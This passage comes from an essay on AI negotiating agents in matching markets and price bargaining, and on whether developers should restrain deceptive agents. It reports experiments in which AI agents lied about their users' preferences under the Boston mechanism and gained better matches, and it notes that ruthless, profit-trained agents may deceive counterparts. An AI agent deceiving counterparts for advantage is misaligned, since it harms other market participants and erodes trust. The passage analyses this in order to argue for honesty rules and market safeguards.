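| Applicants choose in random order | 99% to 100% | 40% to 60% |

The comparison for random order is rough because the human experiments used different instructions. But the AI agents were more honest where honesty was the best strategy, whereas people were more honest under the adjusted version. Under the Boston system, the AI agents often lied, and lying often got their users better matches. This suggests that the same model can be honest or dishonest depending on what the system rewards. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for AI agents may need stricter protection against manipulation than markets for people do.

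A central system also reduces the advantage of an expensive agent. Vaccaro, who ran the MIT competition, warned in the Financial Times that bargaining power could become more unequal if the best agents go mainly to wealthy people. Under deferred acceptance, an agent can do no better than submit its user's true ranking. But the system must be simple enough for cheap models to understand. Under the more complicated *top trading cycles*, submitting the true ranking is also the best strategy, but Gemini's agents generally did so only 70% to 90% of the time. They were also somewhat less honest in the job market than in the other two markets, although only the names of the participants had changed.

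The study gave every agent its user's exact preferences. In Project Swap, Claude's rankings agreed with people's own on only 61% of pairs. A central system that works from wrong rankings will produce matches that are stable under those rankings but not under users' actual preferences.

Prices are harder to handle than matches. In a survey on whether a market can allocate goods well without people revealing everything they want, Aldridge concludes that the impossibility results for market design still hold in new kinds of markets, though the resulting losses change. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the most relevant result in 1983. When a buyer and a seller have private price limits that may or may not overlap, no voluntary system can ensure that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy.

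Removing the incentive to exaggerate can reduce the surplus from trade. In a standard example, the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If both submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's price is at least the seller's, agents that exaggerate as much as is profitable will capture about 84% of the possible surplus, and no system can do better on average. A marketplace could remove the incentive to exaggerate by fixing the price at $50 and letting each side accept or refuse. That would capture 75%, about 9 percentage points less, because it prevents some worthwhile trades, such as one between a buyer who would pay $45 and a seller who would take $20.

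Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the agents would otherwise behave. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, where a worthwhile deal was always possible, untrained models closed at least 97.5% of their negotiations. As long as agents close deals this reliably, free haggling probably wastes less than a fixed price would. After training for profit, some agents closed far fewer deals, and a market full of such agents might be better off with the fixed price.

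### Would an honest developer lose its users?

Most of these rules would take years to arrive, but a developer can restrain its own agents now. The usual objection is that its users would get worse deals and switch to a less scrupulous competitor, so the developer would shrink and the agents on the market would be just as ruthless.

How many households a developer would lose by restraining its agents depends on how much ruthlessness earns them. If it earns 2% of the surplus, which is a generous reading of Project Swap, restraint costs the bicycle's buyer $1.20, and he is unlikely to notice. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that people in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model got them worse deals. So the developer would probably lose few households.

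The objection is strongest for large firms. If a supermarket chain bargains over $100 million of surplus a year, 0.02 of that is worth $2 million, and the chain makes enough deals to measure the difference. But large firms also have the most to lose from lawsuits and from suppliers who refuse to deal with them again, and the experiments that measured these gains mostly left out those risks.

An honest agent can also make up for taking a smaller share of the surplus by closing more deals. Suppose a ruthless agent takes 52% of the surplus and closes 95% of its negotiations, while an honest one takes 50%. The honest agent earns as much if it closes 98.8%, or about four more deals in every hundred. It might close those extra deals because sellers can believe what it tells them. But nobody has shown that sellers respond this strongly, and they can't respond at all if they don't know which agents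 are honest.

Banning deception should cost users less than making the agent care about the seller's interests in general, so a developer worried about losing users could start with that ban.

The objection becomes stronger if future models get better at lying profitably. A law that bound all developers would then help the honest ones, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who downloads an open model and trains it at home. A marketplace can still refuse that person's agent. If lying earns $1.20 per deal and the marketplace catches one lie in a hundred, it can make lying unprofitable by requiring a deposit of more than $120 that is forfeited when a lie is caught.
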